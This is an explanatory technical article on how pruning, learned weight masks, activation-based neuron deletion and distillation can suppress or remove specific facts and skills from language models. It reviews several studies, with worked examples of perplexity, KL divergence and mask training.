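# Pruning and distillation as ways to suppress or transfer specific knowledge in large language models

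## Knowledge in model weights, and the difference between hiding it and removing it

A large language model predicts the next word in a text by computing a probability for every possible word, using a set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a very large body of text, so they hold whatever facts the model can state, mixed up with everything else it has learned. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, which can switch off particular facts or skills. Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of the first, which transfers some of what the first can do into new weights. Both methods began largely as ways to make models smaller and cheaper. Researchers now also use them to keep particular knowledge out of a model, but it is hard to tell whether knowledge that a model has stopped expressing has left the weights or has only become harder to reach.

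### How a model stores a fact

A weight scales a signal passing from one part of the network to another. A neuron adds up many scaled signals and passes on the result, usually after applying a simple function that damps weak totals. These parts are stacked in layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many experiments still use, has 117 million weights in 12 layers, and the much larger GPT-3 has 96 layers, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

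Each layer has two main components, attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. In "The cafe on the corner is a", for example, a head can carry what the model has computed about "cafe" to the last position. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the feed-forward layer's output for an input x as φ(xW_K + b_K)W_V + b_V, where the W's and b's are learned numbers and φ is the damping function. One can read this as a lookup in which each neuron has a key, a pattern it compares with the input, and a value, a list of numbers it adds to the output in proportion to the match. A neuron whose key responds to cafes might add a value that makes "restaurant" more likely.

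Researchers disagree about how far facts are stored in these feed-forward layers. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence for storage in these layers and for a rival view that attention heads play the larger role. In one line of work it describes, researchers blocked components one at a time while a model answered factual questions. Early feed-forward layers mainly enriched the model's representation of the subject, and later attention layers extracted the attribute needed for the answer. On this account, recalling a fact depends on a sequence of layers, and blocking any part of that sequence can prevent the answer. Several unrelated facts can also share a neuron, so removing a neuron to delete one fact may damage others.

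A model "knows" a fact if it gives high probability to the right next word. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues write facts as triplets such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant). They turn each triplet into a sentence with its last word missing, such as "A cafe is a ___", and measure the probability the model gives to the missing word.

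### Perplexity and KL divergence on three words

Two measures recur throughout the research. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. For one word it is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave that word; for a longer text it is the geometric mean of those values. KL divergence measures how far one whole probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they are equal. Suppose a model's vocabulary had only three words, and that someone pruned the model to suppress the fact about cafes:

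| After "A cafe is a" | Original model | Pruned model | Uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| restaurant | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| building | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| vehicle | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity of "restaurant" | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| KL divergence from uniform | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0 |

The formula for KL divergence is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)), summed over the words w. With the uniform distribution as P and the original model as Q, "restaurant" contributes ⅓ ln(0.333/0.8) = −0.29 and the other two words together contribute ⅔ ln(0.333/0.1) = 0.80, for a total of 0.51. Swapping P and Q gives 0.46. Because the result depends on their order, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

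Bayazit and colleagues use the measure to push the pruned model towards the uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely, on the facts they want to suppress. They also use it to keep the pruned model's distribution close to the original model's on other facts and on ordinary text.

The invented numbers also show that a single score can easily mislead. Perplexity has doubled and the KL divergence from uniform is close to zero, but "restaurant" is still the most probable word, so the model's top answer is still correct. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also report how far the correct word falls in the model's ranking.

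### What people want from pruning, unlearning and distillation

Pruning multiplies a network's weights by a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight or neuron, which switches off those marked zero. Lizzo and Heck (2026) point out in *Unlearning in LLMs* that pruning is usually used to compress a network, not to target particular knowledge. Selective pruning looks for a knowledge-critical subnetwork, a subset of the weights or neurons whose deletion suppresses the target knowledge (certain facts or a capability) and leaves other abilities nearly unchanged. Masking whole neurons risks suppressing unrelated facts too. Masking single weights is more precise, but Bayazit and colleagues warn that many weights are redundant and that a search among them can overfit.

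Unlearning is the broader term for any change to a trained model that aims to remove target knowledge without retraining from scratch. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) judge retraining on cleaned data impractical at the scale of current models. Most unlearning methods use two collections of text, a forget set with examples of the target knowledge and a retain set with examples of what the model must keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update on the forget set, so each step makes those texts less probable.

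The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and developers needed a way to handle models that had already trained on it. It is still disputed whether the article applies to model weights. EDPB (2024), the EU's board of data protection authorities, held that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, and that the test includes how likely someone is to extract the data. Copyright law has since raised the same issue more sharply. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for the music collecting society GEMA against OpenAI. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports the court's finding that song lyrics memorised in a model are a reproduction. According to the law firm CMS, it made no difference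 that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, since the model could still produce them recognisably. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the same court later reached a similar finding against the music generator Suno, directly contradicting a British ruling. Under the Munich rulings, what a model's weights contain can matter legally, as well as what the model shows users.

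The other main motive for removing knowledge from a model is that some of it is dangerous. A model trained on many texts about chemistry, biology and computer security may help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Training a model to refuse such requests leaves the knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals.

In distillation, a developer trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher model, then runs the student because it is cheaper. The student learns from the teacher's full probability distribution (0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 for the cafe prompt), which contains more information than the single word "restaurant". Training typically reduces the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers already distil models to cut running costs,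 so any effect of distillation on unwanted knowledge would come at little extra expense.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression means that a model no longer expresses the target knowledge under ordinary prompts, even if its weights still hold it. Removal means that the weights no longer contain the information, so no procedure can recover it from them. Outputs alone cannot distinguish the two, because a model that never learned what a cafe is and a model that stores this fact but cannot use it may both give "restaurant" a probability of one third.

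Papers on unlearning do not use "removal" and "suppression" consistently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal as taking examples out of the training data and retraining, because nobody can find and delete one item in a model's weights as one would in a database. The retrained model may still be able to produce the item. For example, a model retrained without a particular phone number can still generate it, having seen many others. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by what their designers intend, classing pruning as suppression and gradient ascent as an attempt at removal. But it argues that gradient ascent also suppresses in practice, because the treated model still recognises the forgotten material and has learned to fail when it appears. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a state between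 behavioural suppression and true forgetting, in which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that does not depend on anyone's intentions. They use the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. It was founded in 1948, but in an imagined second history it was founded in 1949 and every document gives that date. One model is trained in each history, and the same unlearning method is applied to both. If the method removes the fact, the two treated models will not differ in any way that depends on the year, though they may still differ because training involves randomness.

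In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, Y has one bit of uncertainty, and weights from which someone could always recover the year contain that whole bit. If someone with the weights could name the right year nine times in ten, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the weights must still contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the year. If they contain zero bits, no technique can recover the year better than chance, whether it uses clever prompts, further training or direct inspection of neurons.

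Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, because that would take many training runs on data from many invented histories. Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining a treated model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and checking whether other, independent ones come back. Recovering those other facts shows that the weights still held them, but failing to recover them doesn't show that they were removed, since a different attack might succeed.

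The criterion also applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from everything else the model has learned. Someone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, but cannot work out whether it was 1948 or 1949. If a fact follows from other knowledge, the weights will contain information about it even if the model never saw it stated, and reducing the mutual information to zero would also mean destroying that other knowledge. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, found that a model can often rebuild an unlearned fact by reasoning from related ones, and their method searches for those chains of reasoning and cuts them. The problem is worse for broad capabilities. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model that has unlearned a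 dangerous chemical synthesis may work it out again from harmless chemistry. Deeb and Roger accept that their approach does not cover skills such as coding, which do not divide into independent facts.

### Matching an untrained model, or denying a capability

People may want unlearning for privacy or for safety, and a method can achieve one aim without the other. For privacy, the treated model should behave like a model that never trained on certain data, called the forget set. Ren and colleagues formalize this as finding the output distribution that diverges least from that of a model retrained without the forget set. For safety, the treated model should be useless for a particular purpose, even to someone who has the weights and can train them further.

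When the aim is privacy, a method can forget too much. A model that never read "A cafe is a restaurant" might still give "restaurant" a probability of 0.5 because it had read about coffee and waiters. Lowering that probability to zero would overshoot, and might even reveal that someone had tampered with the fact. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this overshoot in a controlled setting by comparing unlearned models with a retrained one. At the same level of forgetting, methods that returned the outputs on the forget set to their earlier state ended at a KL divergence of about 2 to 4 from the retrained model, while methods that only made the forgotten text less likely ended at about 5 to 7.

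Overshoot of that kind matters less for the safety aim, provided the model stays useful elsewhere. The threat is that someone will recover the knowledge. A model can give the same outputs as one retrained without the data and still hold knowledge that a little training brings back, so matching outputs are little assurance against misuse. Even retraining may fall short. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator, CommonCanvas, that was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw a recognisable Mickey, because its training set included people's own photographs of the character. A user can also put missing information in the prompt and have the model reason from it.

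Deeb and Roger say that safety may not require removal in the strict sense, and Ren and colleagues think suppression can suffice in many commercial products. Suppression is a reasonable choice when a company keeps the weights on its own servers and controls who may fine-tune the model. It is much less reassuring once the weights are public, because anyone can try every known attack for as long as they like. Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most workable use of unlearning, because it deals with identifiable pieces of data.

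### What different experiments can settle

Experiments with learned masks search for a small set of weights whose deletion stops a model from producing a fact. They can determine whether such a set exists and whether the rest of the model still works without it, but the model may still store the fact elsewhere. Studies that score weights by importance and delete the highest scorers have the same limit, and are more informative about whether one ability can be removed without damaging others. When researchers know beforehand where a piece of knowledge is stored, they can check whether a method changed the weights that store it or only those used to retrieve it.

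Recovery tests can prove that knowledge stayed in the weights, but repeated failures to recover it only make its absence more plausible. In distillation experiments, a student that starts from random weights has no target knowledge, so anything it learns must come from the teacher's outputs or the training text. Released small models show what survives when companies shrink their products, though developers change many things at once and the cause of a loss is often unclear. Distilling a model after suppression allows a stricter comparison with an oracle model trained without ever seeing the target knowledge. Developers can also plan for deletion from the start by reserving certain parameters for removable knowledge during training, then test whether deleting those parameters removes the knowledge.

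## Experiments that learn which weights to delete

Researchers can't find the weights behind a fact by trying every combination of deletions. Ten weights already have 1,024 possible combinations of on and off, and GPT-2 small has over a hundred million weights. Instead, they freeze the model, attach an adjustable number to each weight, and use gradient descent to learn which weights to switch off. Bayazit and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind on factual knowledge.

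The approach comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. They found that large networks contain much smaller subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original initial values. Other groups then left the weights fixed and trained only the mask, to adapt a model to a new task, probe it for grammar, or test whether a network divides into modules. Most of this work looked for weights that are sufficient for a task, whereas Bayazit and colleagues looked for weights the model cannot compensate for losing, for about a dozen facts at a time. In the closest earlier work, Siyu Ren and Kenny Zhu found much coarser subnetworks in 2022, each covering a large part of a database of facts.

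### How to train a yes-or-no mask

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a number changes slightly, and a switch that is either 0 or 1 cannot change slightly. The standard way round this gives each weight i a real number l_i, which training can adjust, and derives the switch from it in two steps. The first step computes a score between 0 and 1:

s_i = σ((l_i − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

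The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ controls how closely the scores cluster near 0 and 1. The scores follow the Gumbel-Softmax, or concrete, distribution. At any temperature, the score exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(l_i), so raising l_i makes the search more likely to select the weight.

The second step sets m_i to 1 if the score exceeds 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. In this experiment, a 1 puts the weight into the candidate subnetwork, and the researchers test the model with only the remaining weights, (1 − m) ⊙ θ, where θ stands for the pretrained weights and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, a weight with l_i = −2 at temperature 1 has a 12% chance of selection. If the two random numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.67 and the model runs without that weight. If both are 0.5, the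 score is 0.12 and the weight stays.

Unfortunately the threshold brings the original difficulty back, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator handles this with a deliberate mismatch between the forward and backward calculations:

m_i = [1(s_i > 0.5) − s_i]_detach + s_i

The two s_i terms cancel in the forward pass, so m_i is exactly 0 or 1. During the backward pass, the software treats the detached bracket as a constant, so only s_i contributes a gradient. The model therefore runs with a hard switch while training adjusts l_i as if the switch were soft. This gradient is approximate, but it works well enough in practice.

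The search can only delete pretrained weights, not adjust them, so it cannot teach the model a false answer or a refusal. Any change in behaviour comes from the deletions.

### One fact in one training step

Bayazit and colleagues drew seven small sets of connected facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and three from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Each set has 11 to 40 facts. Suppose one set contains (cafe, IsA, restaurant). A training step begins by drawing a mask and running the remaining model on "A cafe is a". Suppose the three-word model from the earlier example still gives "restaurant" a probability of 0.80.

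The suppression loss is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's output, which is 0.51 here. Its gradient with respect to each word's raw score is that word's probability minus its uniform share, so it is +0.47 for "restaurant" and −0.23 for each of the other two words. Training therefore favours deletions that lower the score of "restaurant" and raise the others, and it increases l_i for weights whose signals were pushing "restaurant" up. When the researchers dropped the suppression loss in a trial on three sets of facts, perplexity on the target facts fell by 7.2, because the search then only improved the model's handling of facts in general.

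The program could suppress the target knowledge by damaging the whole model. To prevent this, it also runs the original model and the remaining model in the same step on 250 control facts, such as "A casserole is a dish", and on ten passages of Wikipedia text. Two maintenance losses, one for the control facts and one for the text, penalise the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. Without the control facts, target perplexity rose by 21,141, but perplexity on the control facts also rose by 1,698 because the deletions disrupted every sentence of the form "A something is a something". Without the Wikipedia text, text perplexity rose by 25.9, compared with 0.5 under the full method.

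The fourth term, the sparsity loss, is the average of σ(l_i) over all the weights, which is the expected share of weights that the mask deletes. It keeps the search from removing weights unrelated to the facts. The total loss is 1.5 times the suppression loss, plus the maintenance losses, plus the sparsity loss multiplied by a factor that rises from 2 to 3. Each step updates only the l_i, and the program runs 40,000 steps for GPT-2 small.

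Papers disagree about whether to use a uniform target. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that it may cause the kind of overshoot described earlier. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) defends a uniform target over a set of answer choices, arguing that it removes the existing connection, whereas training on substitute answers only adds confusing ones. However, a uniform output alone cannot confirm that the connection has been removed.

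### What the deletions did to GPT-2

Bayazit and colleagues ran the search on four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. They masked only the large weight matrices in the upper half of the layers, because the lower layers handle basic features of language that factual recall may depend on. As a control, they deleted randomly chosen weights, in the same proportion from each part of the network as the learned mask.

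On GPT-2 small, the learned masks raised average perplexity on the WordNet target facts by 590.9, from a base of 162.4. Random deletions raised it by 24.3. With the learned masks, perplexity on other facts fell by 0.2 from a base of 73.2, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 0.5 from 37.7. The ConceptNet results were similar, with a rise of 636.4 on the target facts, compared with 21.0 for random deletions. This is good evidence that the search found weights specific to these facts, because random deletions did far less damage to the target facts and more to other facts and ordinary text.

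The paper reports a sparsity of 98.6% for these subnetworks, meaning the share of searchable weights that the model keeps. Most pruning papers instead use sparsity to mean the share of weights set to zero, which here is 1.4% of the searchable weights. The upper half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million searchable weights, so each mask removes roughly 600,000 of them to suppress between 11 and 19 facts.

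The average also hides a good deal of variation:

| WordNet fact set | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Ratio | Places the correct word fell in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 51.9 | 114.2 | 2.2 | 84 |
| communication | 96.3 | 201.1 | 2.1 | 117 |
| change | 109.7 | 676.9 | 6.2 | 139 |
| statement | 170.2 | 322.7 | 1.9 | 155 |
| location | 198.0 | 1,008.5 | 5.1 | 345 |
| representation | 210.7 | 432.5 | 2.1 | 38 |
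| magnitude | 299.9 | 2,516.8 | 8.4 | 1,369 |

In four of the seven sets, perplexity roughly doubled, so the model still gave the correct word about half the probability it had before. The "magnitude" set alone accounts for more than half of the total increase. GPT-2 small did not know these facts especially well even before any deletion, when it ranked the correct word about 45th on average. The pruned model's output was also far from the uniform distribution that the suppression loss is meant to produce, which would have a perplexity of about 50,000 because GPT-2 chooses among some 50,000 tokens.

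The larger models showed the same pattern on three of the fact sets. Target perplexity rose by an average of 256 for GPT-2 medium, 5,780 for large and 536 for XL, while perplexity on other facts rose by about 3. Random deletions from the XL model raised target perplexity by only 1.6. But one of the two runs on GPT-2 medium for the "communication" set made the model slightly better at the target facts.

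Since training and testing used the same sentences, the masks might have disrupted particular wordings without affecting the facts. Bayazit and colleagues checked this with 20 other phrasings per relation. Target perplexity rose by 492 to 916, depending on the fact set, while perplexity on the control facts barely rose or even fell. The effect was therefore not limited to one template, but the test is weaker than those increases suggest. The researchers had trained on whichever phrasing the model handled best, and its average perplexity on the others was already 3,231 before the deletion, so the rise was only about 15 to 28%.

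### Single weights or whole neurons

Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks that could only switch off whole neurons, by giving all the weights attached to an input neuron a single shared switch. On the WordNet sets, these masks suppressed the target more strongly, raising its perplexity by 715.9. Although training penalised damage to other facts, the masks also raised perplexity on those facts by 22.2, compared with 8.3 from deleting the same number of neurons at random.

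The likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many more features than it has neurons, so unrelated facts share neurons. A mask over individual weights can remove a neuron's contribution to one computation without affecting its contributions to others. The learned weight masks appear to work this way, since they never removed a complete row or column of a weight matrix and so never switched off any neuron entirely.

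However, a single weight can also be shared among many circuits and contribute differently to each, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). The amount of sharing depends partly on how the model was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then learned masks over neurons and other small components to isolate the part needed for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At equal accuracy, these parts were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well, and deleting them badly damaged performance on the task. Knowledge is evidently easier to remove from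 a network whose components share less, but Gao and colleagues consider such models very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the strongest ordinary ones.

### One critical subnetwork or many

Bayazit and colleagues ran the search three times on each of three fact sets, changing only the random seed. Of all the weights that at least one of the three masks deleted, only 3.7% were deleted by all three. If a fact were stored in one place, repeated searches should find the same weights.

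Whether that is a lot depends on how much overlap chance would produce. Two random masks that each delete a share d of the weights have d² in common and cover 2d − d² between them, so their overlap is d/(2 − d), or 0.7% when d is 1.4%. For three masks at once, the expected overlap is d³/(1 − (1 − d)³), which is about 0.007%. The masks therefore agree hundreds of times more often than random ones would. Some of that agreement comes merely from where they concentrate. The deleted weights cluster in the attention parts of layers 7 and 12, especially in a few heads, and masks that draw from the same small region will coincide more often. (This clustering also gives some support to the view that attention heads play a large part in recalling facts.)

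The small overlap between the masks does not seem to be specific to the facts. Masks for three different fact sets, found with the same seed, shared 3.6% of their weights, almost exactly as much as masks for the same facts found with different seeds. Deleting only the weights common to all three seeds raised target perplexity by 7.9, compared with 379 for a typical complete mask.

Deleting the union of the three masks raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the first mask did not delete the only copy of the facts, since the other two should then have had very little left to suppress. General damage cannot explain the increase, because deleting a similar number of extra random weights raised target perplexity far less. Deleting the union did harm some of the model's other knowledge, raising perplexity on control facts by 44.9, roughly as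 much as a random deletion of that size would.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternative subnetworks. They also used GPT-2, with the same kind of trainable switch on the connections between components. Their method builds on DiscoGP, introduced by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. DiscoGP searches for a subnetwork that can perform the task with everything else set to zero, and without which the rest of the model fails. Chen and colleagues ran the search once, then again with a penalty for reusing connections. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

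The two searches found subnetworks of 1,158 and 1,289 connections with 96 in common, an overlap of 4.1%. Each one alone produced the right name every time. But deleting the first cut the full model's accuracy to 46%, no better than chance, even though 93% of the second was still in place. So deleting one subnetwork can stop a behaviour even when most of another subnetwork capable of the same behaviour remains in the model.

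Across 20 searches without the penalty, the subnetworks had only 20 connections in common out of 6,560. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no essential core. Their results complicate this a little, because a subnetwork of three connections chose the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. Deleting any two of the three from the full model cut accuracy to about 31%. Deleting any one made almost no difference, so researchers who delete components one at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

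Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. To a first approximation, a model's preference for one word over another is a sum of small contributions from its connections. If the contributions are 3, 2 and 1, a total of 3 can come from the first alone or from the other two together. With thousands of connections, the number of subsets with almost the same total is enormous. The model's answer depends only on whether the total exceeds a margin, so many different subsets give the same answer. Chen and colleagues prove that such subsets exist under mild assumptions about superposition.

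Some of the disagreement between searches comes from the search procedure. When Chen and colleagues trained masks with another method to reproduce the model's whole output distribution, not only the right name, the least similar pair of subnetworks overlapped by 34%, up from 6%. *Certified Circuits* (2026) found circuits in image-recognition models by combining results from 1,000 random subsets of the example images, and these circuits overlapped by more than 95% from one seed to the next. Stability across seeds does not show that a circuit is unique, because a procedure can keep finding the same circuit even when others would work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews further cases, including one in which different wordings of the same naming task led to systematically different circuits.

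### Fine-tuning the model after the deletion

Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether a pruned model could use the suppressed knowledge after further training. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions built from ConceptNet, and could identify the ConceptNet fact behind the answer for 363 of its 1,221 test questions. They learned a mask for those facts, deleted the masked weights from GPT-2 small, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the benchmark's training questions in three ways. Head tuning trains only a small answer layer on top of the frozen model. LoRA adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, so the deleted ones stay at zero. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including the deleted ones.

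| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy of unpruned model on relevant questions (%) | Change after learned mask | Change after random mask | Change on all test questions after learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.2 | −14.4 | −3.2 | −6.8 |
| LoRA | 48.7 | −4.0 | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8 | −3.6 | +2.4 | −5.1 |

With head tuning, the pruned model scored 22.8% on the relevant questions, barely better than guessing. This is a real loss, because even training the answer layer on a whole training set recovered little. LoRA restored most of the lost accuracy, leaving a drop of 4.0 points, or about 14 questions. Random deletion accounts for nearly half of that drop. With full fine-tuning, accuracy dropped less on the relevant questions than across the whole test, so the damage no longer looked specific to the suppressed facts.

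The recovery under LoRA is evidence against complete removal, because the deleted weights were still at zero. It doesn't quite prove that the facts had survived elsewhere in the model, since the training questions came from the same database and could have retaught some of the missing knowledge. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The neuron masks give another reason not to rely on perplexity. They suppressed facts more strongly than the weight masks, but after LoRA or full fine-tuning, models pruned with them scored slightly higher on the relevant questions than unpruned models.

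### Learned masks on larger models

The largest model Bayazit and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights. Others have since trained masks on larger and newer models, usually for other purposes. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns which weights to delete from a fine-tuned model to improve its performance. *SafeEvo* (2026) uses masks over neurons to isolate the part of a model that produces refusals, then fine-tunes only that part.

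The work most directly relevant to removal is *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), which used a learned mask to restore facts instead of deleting them. The study began with ROME and MEMIT, two editing methods that change weights in one or a few feed-forward layers so that a model gives a new answer, for example that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. These edits succeed by the usual tests. After ROME edited the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5, the model preferred the original answer in only 1.7% of cases.

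Holmov and colleagues then trained a single mask over the edited layer, using 3,000 different edits and rewarding deletions that made the original answer more likely than the new one. They tested it on 1,700 edits not used in training. Deleting 15.3% of the layer's weights restored the preference for the original answer in 68% of these cases. On GPT-2 XL and the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, deleting 10% restored it in 82% and 79% of cases, respectively. Because the mask was the same for every fact and was not trained on the test facts, it could not have supplied the original answers, which must have remained in the edited models. Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads in later layers, which respond so strongly to the edited layer's amplified signal that the original fact never reaches the output.

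This result came from an edit rather than a deletion, so it does not prove that the facts Bayazit and colleagues suppressed survived in the same way. It does show that a model can appear to have lost a fact when only the route to the output is blocked. A mask that deletes 600,000 weights to suppress a dozen or so facts removes enough to block such routes too. The search shows that a small, selective deletion can stop GPT-2 from expressing certain facts, which was far from obvious beforehand. But it rewards any deletion that has this effect, whether the weights stored the facts or only carried them, and the researchers had no independent record of where GPT-2 stores facts about cafes.

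## Experiments that score weights and neurons, then cut

Training a mask can take tens of thousands of steps for a single small set of facts. Scoring takes much less compute. Researchers run example texts through the model, calculate how much each neuron or weight contributes, and delete units based on these scores. Engineers who compress models have long used such scores to find parts they can delete without loss. To suppress particular knowledge, researchers score every unit on both the forget set and the retain set, then delete the units that matter for the forget set but little for the retain set.

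### Comparing a neuron's activity on two sets of text

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced a simple version called selective pruning. It relies on a neuron's activation, the number the neuron passes on. Most neurons have activations near zero on most inputs, so a neuron with large activations on a set of texts probably helps to process them. Pochinkov and Schoots tried several measures of importance and mainly used the average size of the activation, ignoring its sign:

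I(D, n) = (1/|D|) Σ |z(d)|

Here z(d) is the activation of neuron n on example d, and |D| is the number of examples in the set D. The score compares the two sets:

Score(n) = I(forget set, n) / (I(retain set, n) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the goal is to remove a model's ability to write code. Neuron A has an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text, so it scores about 6. Neuron B averages 0.9 on both, so it scores about 1. The method deletes neuron A first, even though neuron B is more active on code, because the model uses neuron B just as much for other text.

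The ratio can mislead when both averages are tiny. A neuron that averages 0.02 on code and 0.001 elsewhere would score about 20 if ε is negligible, although it contributes little in either case. Activation also doesn't account for the weights leading out of the neuron, and if those are small, even a strong response has little effect.

Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons, recalculated every score on the damaged model, and repeated this 50 times until none were left. They recalculated the scores because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Testing the model after every round also showed how much general ability it lost as it lost more coding ability.

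Meta's OPT-6.7B, which has 6.7 billion weights, was one of the largest models in the main experiment. The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large general text collection, with most of the code filtered out. The researchers measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) was right. When accuracy on code had fallen by 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20%. Stopping the pruning when general accuracy had fallen by 5% reduced code accuracy by only about 35%. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on general text had doubled.

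Some neurons are more important for code than for other text, but removing them is a poor trade-off for anyone who wants to keep using the model. The cuts are also large, with one round removing about 10,000 neurons from OPT-6.7B, and with them some 86 million weights. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect, because programming languages draw on more of the same skills.

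Suppressing a tendency harmed general performance less than suppressing a skill did. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 6.5% of attention neurons in GPT-2 Large that were most active on toxic comments. The share of the model's outputs that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5.

They also compared deletions in the feed-forward layers with deletions in the attention layers, using the largest gap that opened up between the loss of accuracy on code and the loss on general text:

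| Model | Gap when deleting feed-forward neurons (points) | Gap when deleting attention neurons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons were the better target in three models, but in Pythia there was almost no difference. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect this is because the other three models were trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons at each training step, and Pythia was not. This surprised them, because they had expected dropout to encourage spare copies and so make skills harder to separate. The four models also differ in their training data and other details, so the explanation remains a guess.

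In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) later tested selective pruning on newer models with between 2 and 70 billion weights. Pruning suppressed grade-school mathematics while preserving Python coding. When they tried to suppress coding and preserve mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even after losing only 0.01% of their neurons (fewer than 50 in Llama 3 8B). Li and colleagues attribute this to neurons that serve both skills, and found neurons in a small Gemma model that respond to both programming keywords and numbers. The narrow retain set may also have contributed, because scoring neurons by the ratio of their activity on code to their activity on mathematics doesn't protect those that ordinary English depends on.

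One alternative that Li and colleagues propose leaves every weight unchanged. It records the range of activations typical of a skill, such as answering mathematics questions, and replaces the model's answer with an error message whenever new activations fall within that range. In most of their tests, scores on the target skill fell by more than 80% and other scores by less than 10%. A model can therefore show a large, selective loss of a skill while its weights still hold everything they held before.

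### Estimating what a deletion would do

Gradients give a more direct estimate of a unit's effect, because they measure how the model's output changes when the unit changes slightly. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used gradients to find neurons associated with memorised private data. They trained BERT-base, an early Google model that fills in missing words, on emails from the energy company Enron, then tried to suppress 20 phone numbers it had memorised.

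A gradient measured at a single point can be small even for an important neuron. If the model gives the next digit a probability near 1, a slight change to the neuron hardly affects that probability, but switching the neuron off might change it a lot. DEPN therefore raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the normal activation to get the neuron's score. Wu and colleagues then set to zero about 200 of the highest-scoring neurons, roughly 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in BERT-base.

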